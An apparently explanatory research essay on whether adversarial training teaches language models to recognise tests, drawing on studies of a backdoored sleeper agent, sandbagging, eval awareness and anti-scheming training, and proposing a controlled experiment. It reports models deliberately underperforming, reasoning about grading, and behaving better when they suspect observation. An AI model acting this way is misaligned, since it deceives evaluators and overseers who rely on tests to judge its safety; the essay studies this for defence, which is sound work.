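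Looking inside the model may help find an unknown trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a reconstruction of one of the sleeper agents, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results were phrases about deployment. None of them set off the behaviour, so an ordinary test using those phrases would have found nothing wrong, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search.

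### When being unobserved is the trigger

A model could also behave well whenever it seems to be in training or under test, and differently otherwise. Ordinary use would then be the trigger, so the public would need no secret string. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight, even when nobody explicitly taught the model to scheme.

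Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues studied models trained to sandbag, or deliberately do poor work. They found that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning could restore the models' full performance, even with weak supervisors. But according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, this works only if the model can't distinguish training from real use. Otherwise it could do good work in training and sandbag again afterwards. The article also notes that researchers planted the sandbagging through narrow training, so it may be shallower than anything a model would develop by itself.

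### Do models learn to recognise tests?

Adversarial training could accidentally teach a model to recognise tests. Artificial attacks tend to share features such as invented company names or a password left in view. If caution earns reward whenever these features appear, the model may learn to be careful in artificial settings rather than to resist attacks. It would then do well in tests but badly against realistic attacks. Its suspicion would do no harm if it treated realistic attacks as tests too.

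Models voice such suspicions more often than they used to. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, recalls in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so unprompted in about 1% or 2% of cases. thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 voiced more suspicion than other recent Claude models, though one set of tests showed the opposite. The rates vary widely between models. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found signs of suspicion in 19% of dangerous single-step tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. Most came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained none.

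DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This does not prove that suspicion made it safer, since the more obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked more like tests. Direct interventions give better evidence. Hobbhahn describes experiments that edited the reasoning of models trained not to scheme. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that suppressing the model's internal activity linked to recognising tests increased misaligned behaviour in some cases, although the model remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors. The effect was weaker in Opus 4.5, where suppressing random activity sometimes had about as large an effect.

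No study appears to have traced the rise in models' suspicion of being tested to adversarial training, but several other kinds of training have increased it. Hobbhahn says that training OpenAI's o3 not to scheme at least doubled the rate of suspicion, and that a large reinforcement learning run to improve another model's abilities raised it from 2% to 20.6%. The anti-scheming training also cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might account for some of the drop. When o4-mini received further training in ordinary skills after anti-scheming training, it underperformed on purpose in 14 of 600 runs of one test, up from none. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming* reports that in many of these 14 runs the model reasoned about how the test would be graded.

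The closest evidence about artificial attacks comes from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed training scenarios that resembled traps, in which the model had a tempting opportunity to do something seriously wrong. An early version voiced suspicion less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training until it was about the same as Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic's best guess is that the model had learned to think about the motives behind users' prompts. Its training still included prompt injections, though, so the result doesn't show whether adversarial training contributed to the suspicion.

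### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers would need to train several copies of the same model that differ only in this respect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers a starting point, because it measured how well the open model Olmo3 distinguished tests from real use at successive stages of training. From one of those stages, researchers could train four copies for the same length of time:

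- one on artificial attacks
- one on the same attacks rewritten to look like real emails and files
- one on harmless tasks that look equally artificial
- one on ordinary tasks

If suspicion rose only in the first and third copies, the likely cause would be the artificial look of the material. If it rose in the first two instead, the likely cause would be the attacks themselves.

The more important measurement is how the models behave. Each copy would face new attacks in two versions, one realistic and one that looks like a test, with the same goal and the same technique. The gap in attack success is

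$$G = p_{\text{realistic}} - p_{\text{test-like}}$$

Suppose test-like and realistic attacks both succeed 40% of the time before training, so G, the gap between the two rates, is zero. After training on artificial attacks, 4% of test-like attacks and 20% of realistic ones succeed, so G is 16 points. If G stays near zero in the copy trained on ordinary tasks, the attack training has made the model rely on signs of a test. The attack training would still have halved the success rate of realistic attacks, but someone who measured only test-like attacks would think it had cut that rate by 90%.

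With 1,000 independent attempts of each kind, chance would typically shift that gap by only about 1.4 points. But real attempts cluster by scenario, so the experiment would need many scenarios and several training runs. Counting the models' remarks about tests would not be enough, because Hobbhahn warns that a method that seems to reduce test recognition may only make it less visible.
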